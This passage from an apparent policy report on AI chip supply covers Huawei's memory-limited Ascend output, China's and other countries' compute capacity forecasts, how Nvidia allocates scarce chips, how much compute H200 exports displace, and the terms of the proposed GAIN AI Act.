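| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

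Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US export controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also adds a little from a smaller maker, XMC, and allows five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished accelerator. On those assumptions, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

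Huawei's 4% share in 2026 and 1% share in 2028 are not comparable, because the first counts chips with any kind of memory and the second counts only those with Chinese HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026, so its share would double by 2028. This narrower count leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use other memory. Adding the 750,000 of these that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would raise that year's share from 0.5% to about 2%. Huawei could keep making such chips, though its published plans through 2029 do not mention doing so, and their slower memory limits which tasks they do well.

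Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's output with Chinese HBM into two parts: how many times as much usable HBM Nvidia has, and how many times as much computing power it gets per gigabyte.

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory shortage would thus ease considerably, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel out much of the gain.

### Why the chips are slower

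China cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines that need several passes to print each fine layer, which is slower and allows more errors. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

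Huawei can make up for some of this with larger dies, but those fail more often. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of working dies (the yield) drops exponentially as each die gets bigger. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimeters would yield much less on an AI die of 800:

0.70<sup>800/137</sup> ≈ 12%

Huawei cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the defect rate in this example, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that SMIC's actual yield was below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, for chips of the same 7 nm generation.

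They also found that Chinese chips were catching up. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast in 2025. The gap has since widened again. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The newer comparison uses 4-bit numbers, which favor Nvidia's latest designs, while the older one used 16-bit numbers. But the new Ascend is also a smaller chip that Huawei can make without TSMC's help, and part of the earlier progress came from dies that TSMC made.

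### Where the forecast could be wrong

Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and it would cost more than $40 billion. A change in policy could matter more. If the United States and its allies let China buy HBM or better chipmaking equipment, the main limits in Epoch AI's model would no longer apply.

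**Faster growth after 2028.** In an optimistic case for China, its factories process 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia will probably make much more in 2030, which would make Huawei's output a smaller percentage of Nvidia's that year.

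Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its newest system joins up to 8,192, while Nvidia's fastest networks join 72. But data moving between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share connections, which can leave processors waiting. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. As more Chinese labs use Ascend chips, Huawei can find and fix more problems, so the chips may improve faster than their specifications suggest.

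Some forecasts are more optimistic about China's processors. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. They calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 of those wafers to make millions of Ascend dies a month. If they are right, SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei has memory for, which fits Epoch AI's view that memory is the main limit for now.

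Huawei has also sped up its plans. It will launch the Ascend 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The 960DT is now three quarters ahead of schedule, but Huawei admits that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

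Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Chinese chipmakers often pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial sellers. CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, a more advanced type, and plans to expand production substantially in 2027, which will be an early test of Epoch AI's forecast.

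Other Chinese designers may also need more from the same Chinese suppliers. The November 2026 US rule also tightened controls on the foreign factories that make and package chips. Several Chinese designers responded by emphasizing their use of domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. One of them, Biren, said it had already replaced the foreign parts and services it needed.

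### China's own home-first policy

American proposals would give domestic buyers first claim on scarce chips, whereas China's policy mainly protects its own chip sellers by limiting how many foreign chips Chinese companies can buy.

In autumn 2025, the Chinese government required new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that most Chinese data centers have received some state money, so the rule could cover much of the market. But Reuters's sources did not know whether it applied nationwide.

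Beijing then limited imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States had decided to allow. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts said Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

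Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland and allowed them to ship it to Hong Kong, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

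This policy deprives Chinese AI developers of a lot of computing power. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong in November have about two-thirds as much rated computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing may yet let more of them in. According to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Beijing has also signaled that some companies could buy a new Nvidia chip for professional workstations.

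The policy has worked well for Chinese chipmakers. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and expects Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to rise to about 50% (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). But China has a shortage of AI chips, and Nvidia still leads in frontier training there (Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026)). DeepSeek reportedly plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models rather than train them. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

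### Announced and running capacity elsewhere

Outside the United States, China and Europe, companies and governments have announced almost 24 gigawatts of very large AI data centers. The list below comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI:

| Country | Announced gigawatt-scale projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 5 GW |
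| India | 3 | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2 | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2 | 2.5 GW |

Much less capacity is running. Stargate UAE is projected to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. That equals about 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would need roughly 0.2 gigawatts, or 4% of the Emirati total. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts running at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, if companies build most of what they have announced. Japan has no project on the gigawatt list, but companies plan several sites there of a few hundred megawatts each. American projects such as OpenAI's Stargate are also far from complete.

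Many of the foreign sites, like Stargate UAE, would not give their host country its own frontier AI. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, agreed in 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data center for xAI, and Google announced a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, India. The partners in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris include the French developer Mistral, but also Nvidia and the Emirati investment company MGX.

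South Korea has kept more of its planned capacity in domestic hands. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the Korean government and four Korean groups, including Samsung and the internet company Naver, which could train their own models on them. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the chips would equal about 650,000 H100s, similar to what xAI had at the end of 2025. That would be enough for one serious developer if the buyers pooled their chips.

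### A forecast to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 373 by 2031. In this forecast, growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold because suppliers cannot expand quickly enough. It checks the total against chip production, assuming that chipmakers will have about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines by 2031. If they used half of those machines' capacity for AI, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for 390 to 430 gigawatts.

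The forecast then divides the total among regions. For Europe, Europe 2031 added up known and announced sites. For China, it followed work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed a rise from about 11% to 15%. It estimated the rest of the world's share partly from the announcements in the table above, and the United States gets what is left. Europe 2031 also worked out an alternative in which Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% of the world's compute:

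| Region | Main forecast | Capacity in 2031 | If Europe reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 257 GW | About 60% |
| China | 15% | 56 GW | 13.5% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | 21 GW | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 GW | Slightly under 11% |

An ambitious European policy would take a share of AI training capacity mainly from the United States. Europe would attract investment from American companies and use chipmakers' dependence on ASML to bargain for more chips. China would lose little because it relies less and less on Western suppliers.

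The supply of electricity in the United States could affect the American share of capacity more than European policy does. In the main forecast, American sites need about 257 gigawatts, up from about 21 at the end of 2025. If they could get only 200 and the remaining chips went abroad, the American share would fall to 54%, even without any new effort by Europe. American companies might still own many of the foreign sites.

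One weakness of the forecast is that it counts European sites by location, regardless of owner, but bases China's current share on ownership. Another is that the rest of the world would need 41 gigawatts to reach an 11% share, but gigawatt-scale announcements total only 24, so smaller or later projects would have to supply the other 17.

Measuring in gigawatts also overstates China's share, because Chinese companies have about 11.5% of the world's AI power capacity but only about 5% of its computing power. If that ratio held, 15% of the power in 2031 would give China about 7% of the computing power, and the United States would have about three-quarters. Even 7% would be hard to reach with Chinese chips alone. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most a tenth of the world's, and only if American chipmakers had stopped growing in 2028. China would probably need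 something close to that case, or continued imports, to reach the forecast share.

### Do buyers build their own when a supplier lets them down?

Critics of home-first policies warn that foreign buyers will respond by creating competitors. Two older cases partly support them.

**Enriched uranium.** Most nuclear power plants run on enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the easily split isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. In the early 1970s, US government plants enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors in the non-communist world. The US Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to commit years in advance, and in mid-1974 it stopped signing new contracts because its three plants had no capacity left. It also gave some foreign customers only conditional contracts, so they could not be sure of getting fuel.

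European plants then took much of the market. Eurodif, a French-led group, opened a large plant at Tricastin in southern France in 1979, and Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, expanded using the more efficient gas centrifuge. The United States closed the last of its old plants in 2013, which left Urenco's plant in New Mexico as the only large commercial enrichment plant in the country.

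Europe's effort to build its own supply began before the 1974 closure. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners set up Eurodif in 1973. The American decision gave these projects more customers and a stronger political case, and probably helped them grow faster. The commission also closed its order book to new American customers, so the case is better evidence about running out of capacity than about favoring domestic buyers.

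**India's supercomputers.** In the late 1980s, the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted, partly because India could have used it for nuclear weapons research. The United States instead sold India a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which introduced its first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. The machine linked many small processors and divided each problem among them.

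The refusal was a more direct cause here, though other Indian laboratories were already working on parallel computers. India replaced only part of what it had tried to buy. It learned to build a useful machine from parts that other countries would still sell it. The PARAM 8000 used processors from Inmos, a British company, and India did not become a major maker of advanced processors.

Neither case shows how often buyers build their own industries. Writers tend to overlook the buyers that waited, paid more or did without.

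### How AI chips differ

Replacing American AI chips would be harder than replacing American uranium enrichment or a single Cray supercomputer. France and the Urenco countries already knew how to enrich uranium, and the French plant at Tricastin ran for more than 30 years. By contrast, a country that built an AI chip industry would have to keep improving it, because new chips make up most of the world's AI computing power within a year. India could buy processors from Britain as a substitute for a Cray, but US export rules now cover many foreign-made chips and the tools needed to make them.

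Buyers also have no large alternative supplier yet. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so it has few chips to sell to a country the United States turns away. Developing countries could soon run on Huawei systems, as David Sacks has warned, only if Chinese memory production increased greatly, and a big surplus is unlikely before about 2030. The risk would grow after that, and a buyer that started designing software for Huawei's chips now would be better prepared to switch.

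American allies also have bargaining power, which uranium customers in 1974 mostly lacked. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make machines, memory and materials that American chip companies need. If the United States treated these countries badly, they could demand chips in return for those supplies, which would be much quicker than building a complete chip industry of their own.

China is the clearest recent case of a buyer building its own supply. Nvidia said it had 95% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2022, and by 2026 Chinese designers had more than half. American export controls gave them a protected market and an urgent reason to improve. But the effort began before the controls, as it had in Europe in the 1970s. China's government named hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI plan, two years before the United States restricted sales to Huawei. The controls also slowed the Chinese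 industry's growth by cutting off the memory and equipment it needed.

### What buyer governments have done since 2025

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Poland, Portugal and other EU members. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned and argued that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's interest. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

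The European Commission has since promoted sovereign compute, meaning AI capacity under a country's own law, ownership or both. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "AI gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If all five used Blackwell chips, their combined computing power would equal about 1.25 million H100s, less than that of the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. The plan would give European developers more reliable access to computing power, but the chips would still come mainly from American designers.

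South Korea's order from Nvidia and India's subsidized pool of about 38,000 accelerators for startups and researchers follow the same approach. Japan's government has gone further and is paying for much of Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML. If Rapidus succeeds, American chip designers could become its customers and depend less on Taiwan.

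Most governments outside China have therefore tried to buy more American-designed chips rather than develop alternatives. This puts them in competition with American buyers for TSMC's limited supply.

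## Who gets AI chips when there are not enough?

In 2026 AI chips have gone mainly to companies that could commit to years of purchases or found someone to guarantee their payments. In August, Nvidia's customers forecast enough demand to double its sales in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but Nvidia expected about 70% growth because parts were short, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). By November it expected about 75%, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Those figures imply that Nvidia could supply about seven-eighths of what its customers wanted. The real shortfall may be smaller, because buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage.

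Within the limits of export controls, Nvidia chooses who goes short, and it does not publish its rules for doing so.

### From the parts supplier to the user

Nvidia reserves parts long before it sells the chips that use them. It books processor wafers and packaging at TSMC, high-bandwidth memory from the three companies that make it, and smaller items such as substrates, the layered boards on which packaged chips sit. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Kinsus agreed to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times, but Nvidia does not expect all of it until the third quarter of 2028.

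Nvidia's promises to suppliers have grown almost eightfold in a year, while its revenue has doubled:

| End of | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2026), the next two from Nvidia's quarterly report, and the last from an automated summary of a later filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Most of the July total was for memory and manufacturing capacity, and nearly all of it was due by January 2029. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, so it may not spend the full amount. Smaller chip designers that want memory in 2027 still have to compete for what the largest buyers leave.

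Large customers then make similar promises to Nvidia. Amazon's cloud business agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the two years to July 2028. That is about 250,000 a quarter, or a sixth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in an average quarter of 2026. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia also took $15.6 billion in advance payments in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, twice as much as a year earlier. Most buyers must pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia has given some companies with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay.

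Nvidia then divides its output among customers. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, or 56% of the total. Smaller cloud companies, other businesses and government-backed projects bought the rest. Customers' unpaid bills are a poor guide to who uses the chips. Five direct customers accounted for 70% of what Nvidia was owed in July, but many direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for someone else, and a buyer with a year to pay will owe more than one that pays on delivery.

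Cloud companies then allocate many chips a second time by renting them out. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent largely from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The largest cloud companies also rent capacity from smaller ones when their own data centers are full. A cloud company that develops its own models has to choose between using its chips and renting them to a competitor.

### How Nvidia chooses

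Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in allocating them to a data center that was not ready. Requiring data centers to be ready favors buyers that already have power and buildings. Huang resigned in November 2026. Colette Kress, the finance chief and now also interim chief executive, described the weeks around the change as business as usual.

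Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, while neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius built their businesses on Nvidia's products. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first to receive systems with Nvidia's new Rubin chips, alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

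Nvidia also helps some of these companies pay. Lenders usually want a neocloud to find one long-term tenant for a whole data center before they will finance it. Under a new arrangement, Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, which guarantees the lenders a minimum income. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rent above that minimum, as well as the money from selling the chips.

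Nvidia gives frontier labs even more help. It had invested nearly $50 billion in them by August 2026, and it expects labs that rely on its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. Nvidia therefore influences who can afford its chips as well as who receives them. A competitor without Nvidia's backing may have the same technical need for chips but be unable to borrow the money to buy them.

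### Chips from Google and Amazon

A company can avoid Nvidia's queue by designing its own accelerators or buying them from another company that does. Google designs its TPUs and works with Broadcom, which helps turn the designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture. Some customers now buy TPUs instead of renting them through Google's cloud. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems. Anthropic also rents Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the Trainium chips Anthropic had at Amazon's Indiana campus matched the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100s.

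Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon need the same scarce parts as Nvidia's. The four companies together take 80% to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If Google gets more memory, there is less for Nvidia. Using chips other than Nvidia's gives a lab like Anthropic more bargaining power and protects it if one supplier has problems, but it adds little to the world's chip supply in the short term.

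### Who waits

**Startups** with enough money can usually rent chips. Nvidia says investors put more than $400 billion into AI startups in the first half of 2026, and that the startups spend about 70% of such funding on computing. A startup without a large investor has to rent for short periods at market prices, and cannot offer a supplier the long commitment that would give it priority.

**Universities** were short of advanced chips even before the 2026 shortage. Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic AI researchers for a 2024 paper, *$100K or 100 Days*. Only about a tenth could use H100s, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and tight budgets probably explain more of the problem than Nvidia's allocation. But a fixed research grant buys less computing time when chip rental prices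 rise.

**Smaller clouds** with Nvidia's support are growing very fast. Those with neither that support nor a long-term tenant may be unable to get the loans they need to order chips.

**Foreign governments** have had better access to chips than their complaints might suggest. Nvidia's sales to government-backed projects in the US and abroad, which it calls sovereign AI, grew 35% between the spring and summer quarters of 2026, twice as fast as its overall data center sales. Most of these sales went through regional cloud companies, which can often get land and power that a government would not give to a foreign hyperscaler. Some foreign buyers have to wait for an export license.

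### Waiting times and rents

The shortage will probably last at least another year. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. Many buyers would wait longer than the official delivery time for a chip, since they also need somewhere to put it. SiliconANGLE quotes Huang as saying that land, power and the building shell are "often two to three years out." SiliconANGLE advises companies to seek allocation commitments covering several years and to agree in advance on a substitute, such as a Blackwell chip if Rubin is unavailable.

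Rental prices also point to a shortage. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. The rent for a given chip model normally falls as faster chips arrive, so an increase means demand is growing faster than supply.

Large renters may be paying even more. Anthropic's deal for xAI's first Memphis data center and part of the second costs up to $15 billion a year. If all the money were for the first site's 300,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be:

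$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour

The true price is lower because the deal includes an unknown part of the second site. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so it paid roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. Even if Anthropic's share of the second site were as large as the whole first site, Anthropic would be paying over 40% more than OpenAI did.

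Nvidia has not raised its prices enough to eliminate the queue for its chips. It planned increases for early 2027, but still expected its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) to fall from 75% to about 72% because memory was becoming so expensive. Unless prices are high enough that some buyers drop out and Nvidia can supply all the rest, its choices affect who gets chips.

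### The antitrust investigation

The US Justice Department has investigated whether Nvidia uses its market power to keep customers from buying competitors' chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalized buyers that did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that the department had not subpoenaed it. The department had not sued Nvidia by the end of 2025.

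During a shortage, a supplier could punish a disloyal customer by delivering late, without raising its price. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would do this. Ross had an interest in making the complaint, and later joined Nvidia when it licensed Groq's technology. But regulators in the European Union and China had also asked Nvidia how it allocated supply, according to its annual report for the year to January 2024.

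Nvidia's sales to Google and Amazon suggest that it does not simply punish every customer that uses other chips. Both companies make their own accelerators, and Amazon still got a commitment for 2 million GPUs. However, Nvidia can hardly risk losing customers that large, so its treatment of them is weak evidence of how it treats a small cloud company that buys from AMD. Investigators could compare how much of each customer's order Nvidia delivered and how late, after accounting for whether the customer's data centers were ready. Outsiders cannot do this because Nvidia does not publish its orders or deliveries by customer.

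### Is a chip sold abroad a chip lost at home?

Selling an AI chip abroad leaves roughly one fewer in the United States if the chip uses a scarce part that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer with the power and space to run it. Supporters of putting American buyers first often assume that every chip sold abroad has this effect.

Packaging was the main limit on AI chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025, until TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then became the limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Processor wafers were easier to get in 2024 and 2025, because AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced supply and AI chip designers could outbid phone makers. These wafers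 are becoming scarcer as Nvidia and others move to TSMC's 3 nm process. When an analyst asked Nvidia in August 2026 to rank the constraints, the company said every part of the supply chain was under pressure, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the dispute over sales to China, shows how much the answer depends on the part. It has 141 gigabytes of memory, while the newer B300 has 288. If memory is the limit, the memory in one exported H200 could have gone into about half a B300:

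141 ÷ 288 ≈ 0.49

A B300 has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the domestic buyer loses 0.49 × 2.5, or about 1.2 H100-equivalents, for each H200 the foreign buyer gets. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so the domestic buyer loses slightly more computing power than the foreign buyer gains.

If packaging is the limit, what matters is how much space each chip takes up on TSMC's packaging line. The H200 combines one processor die of 814 square millimeters with six memory stacks, and the B300 combines two dies of about 800 with eight stacks. Each stack covers roughly 110 square millimeters:

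(814 + 6 × 110) ÷ (2 × 800 + 8 × 110) ≈ 0.59

Each exported H200 then displaces 0.59 of a B300, or about 1.5 H100-equivalents. The figure is rough because it leaves out the gaps between the parts. The two chips also use different versions of CoWoS, and TSMC needs time to convert equipment from one to the other.

The range widens if the American buyer wants Nvidia's newest chip. Rubin also has 288 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia rates it at nearly nine times the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. If the memory in an H200 could go into a Rubin instead, the loss would be more than 4 H100-equivalents. In practice it would be smaller, because Rubin uses a newer type of memory and the makers would have to change what they produce. But if 3 nm wafers are the limit, the loss is zero, since Rubin needs them and the H200 does not:

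| Scarce part | Chip the American buyer wants | H100-equivalents lost per exported H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | B300 | 1.2 |
| Packaging | B300 | 1.5 |
| Memory | Rubin | Up to about 4 |
| 3 nm wafers | Rubin | 0 |

All these figures assume that the spare parts would become chips for American buyers. Without a rule reserving those chips, some would also go abroad. The United States' share of all new AI computing power in the first half of 2026 was 78%. If it got the same share of the extra B300s, the domestic loss when memory is the limit would fall from 1.2 to a little under 1.

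The buyer's readiness to install chips matters just as much. Nvidia warned in its annual report that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could reduce its sales. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings, so an extra chip would not have helped it at those sites. By August 2026, though, Nvidia said that every cloud it supplied was using its chips fully, and in the autumn hyperscalers got their first Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. If half the displaced chips would otherwise have sat in storage, the loss from exporting an H200 would be halved for as long as they would have stayed there.

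Some exported chips also use no new parts, because they are already in stock. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Sending one of these to China leaves American buyers with at most one fewer H200, and makes no difference to them if none of them wanted it. Over several years, foreign orders may increase supply, because memory makers build more factories when they expect more sales, but that would do little for an American company that needs chips in 2027.

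### Nvidia's denial, and how much is at stake

Nvidia denies that its sales to China delay American orders. In September 2025 it said that selling the H20, a weaker chip made for China, did not reduce its supply of other products, and that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. That December it said licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply American customers.

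Nvidia's incentives give the denial some support. The company said in August 2026 that its H200 sales to China earned below-average margins. If it could easily use the same parts in a B300 for an American customer, it would usually make more money by doing so. It might still accept lower profits in China to keep developers there using its software.

Nvidia's later statements are the best reply to this. In 2025 it could plausibly say that it had enough older chips, even with long queues for the newest ones. By August 2026 it was telling investors that it could not meet demand and that memory was extremely expensive. A newly made H200 uses memory that Nvidia or another American designer could have bought for another chip, even if the two chips come from different production lines. Nvidia can therefore deliver existing American orders on time, as it promised, and still have less to offer the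 next American customer.

H200 sales to China have so far had little effect on the supply of chips for American buyers. They made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong by November could have a larger effect. If all of them were newly made and memory supply limited production, they displaced B300s with the computing power of about 730,000 H100s, slightly more than xAI had at the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, or 12 days of output. The result would be a short delay if spread across all American buyers, but it could be much more serious for a single lab that needed those chips for its next model.

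## How would a rule that puts domestic buyers first work?

A home-first rule makes a chipmaker meet American demand before it can sell the same kind of chip to China. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would do this by giving American buyers a right of first refusal. A Commerce Department rule in force since January 15, 2026 requires sellers to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders, but it does not give American buyers first refusal. In a shortage like the one in 2026, the bill would probably block nearly all sales of these chips to China. The Commerce rule is looser, and officials have approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China.

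### What the GAIN AI Act requires

Senator Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), S. 3150, on November 6, 2025. It covers data center chips that meet any one of several thresholds. One is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. Another is 1,400 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The bandwidth threshold would cover Nvidia's H20, which has a low TPP but moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

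A seller would need a license to send these chips to a country of concern, which here means mainly countries under US arms embargo, plus Hong Kong and Macau. It would also need one to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in such a country, even if the chips were going somewhere else. In each application, the seller would have to certify that it:

1. published a notice offering the chips and gave "United States persons" at least 15 business days to ask for them;
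2. gave preference to any who asked for some or all of the chips and took "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking;
3. has no backlog of American orders;
4. cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months;
5. is not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

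BIS would have to deny any application without this certificate. It could still refuse one that had it.

The backlog condition is the strictest. A single documented American order counts as a backlog if the seller cannot fill it within standard lead times. The condition also covers orders for comparable chips that use a similar "production process, infrastructure, or supply." Nvidia's H200 and B300 both need high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging, so a delayed American order for B300s could block a sale of H200s to China.

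A seller's statements to investors would also limit what it could certify. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors it expected supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028. It could hardly have certified at the same time that it foresaw no backlog. Its best argument would have been that long waits had become normal, since an order due in eleven months is not late if the normal lead time is a year.

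First refusal would therefore matter most in a mild shortage, when the seller was filling its orders on time but some American buyers still wanted more chips. In a severe shortage, the backlog condition would stop the sale anyway.

The bill sets no order of priority among American buyers and bars federal officials from setting one, so a chipmaker could sell all the chips to a hyperscaler and none to a startup or university. The chipmaker also would not have to publish its customers' names, prices or delivery dates, so a disappointed buyer would find it hard to tell whether it had been treated fairly.

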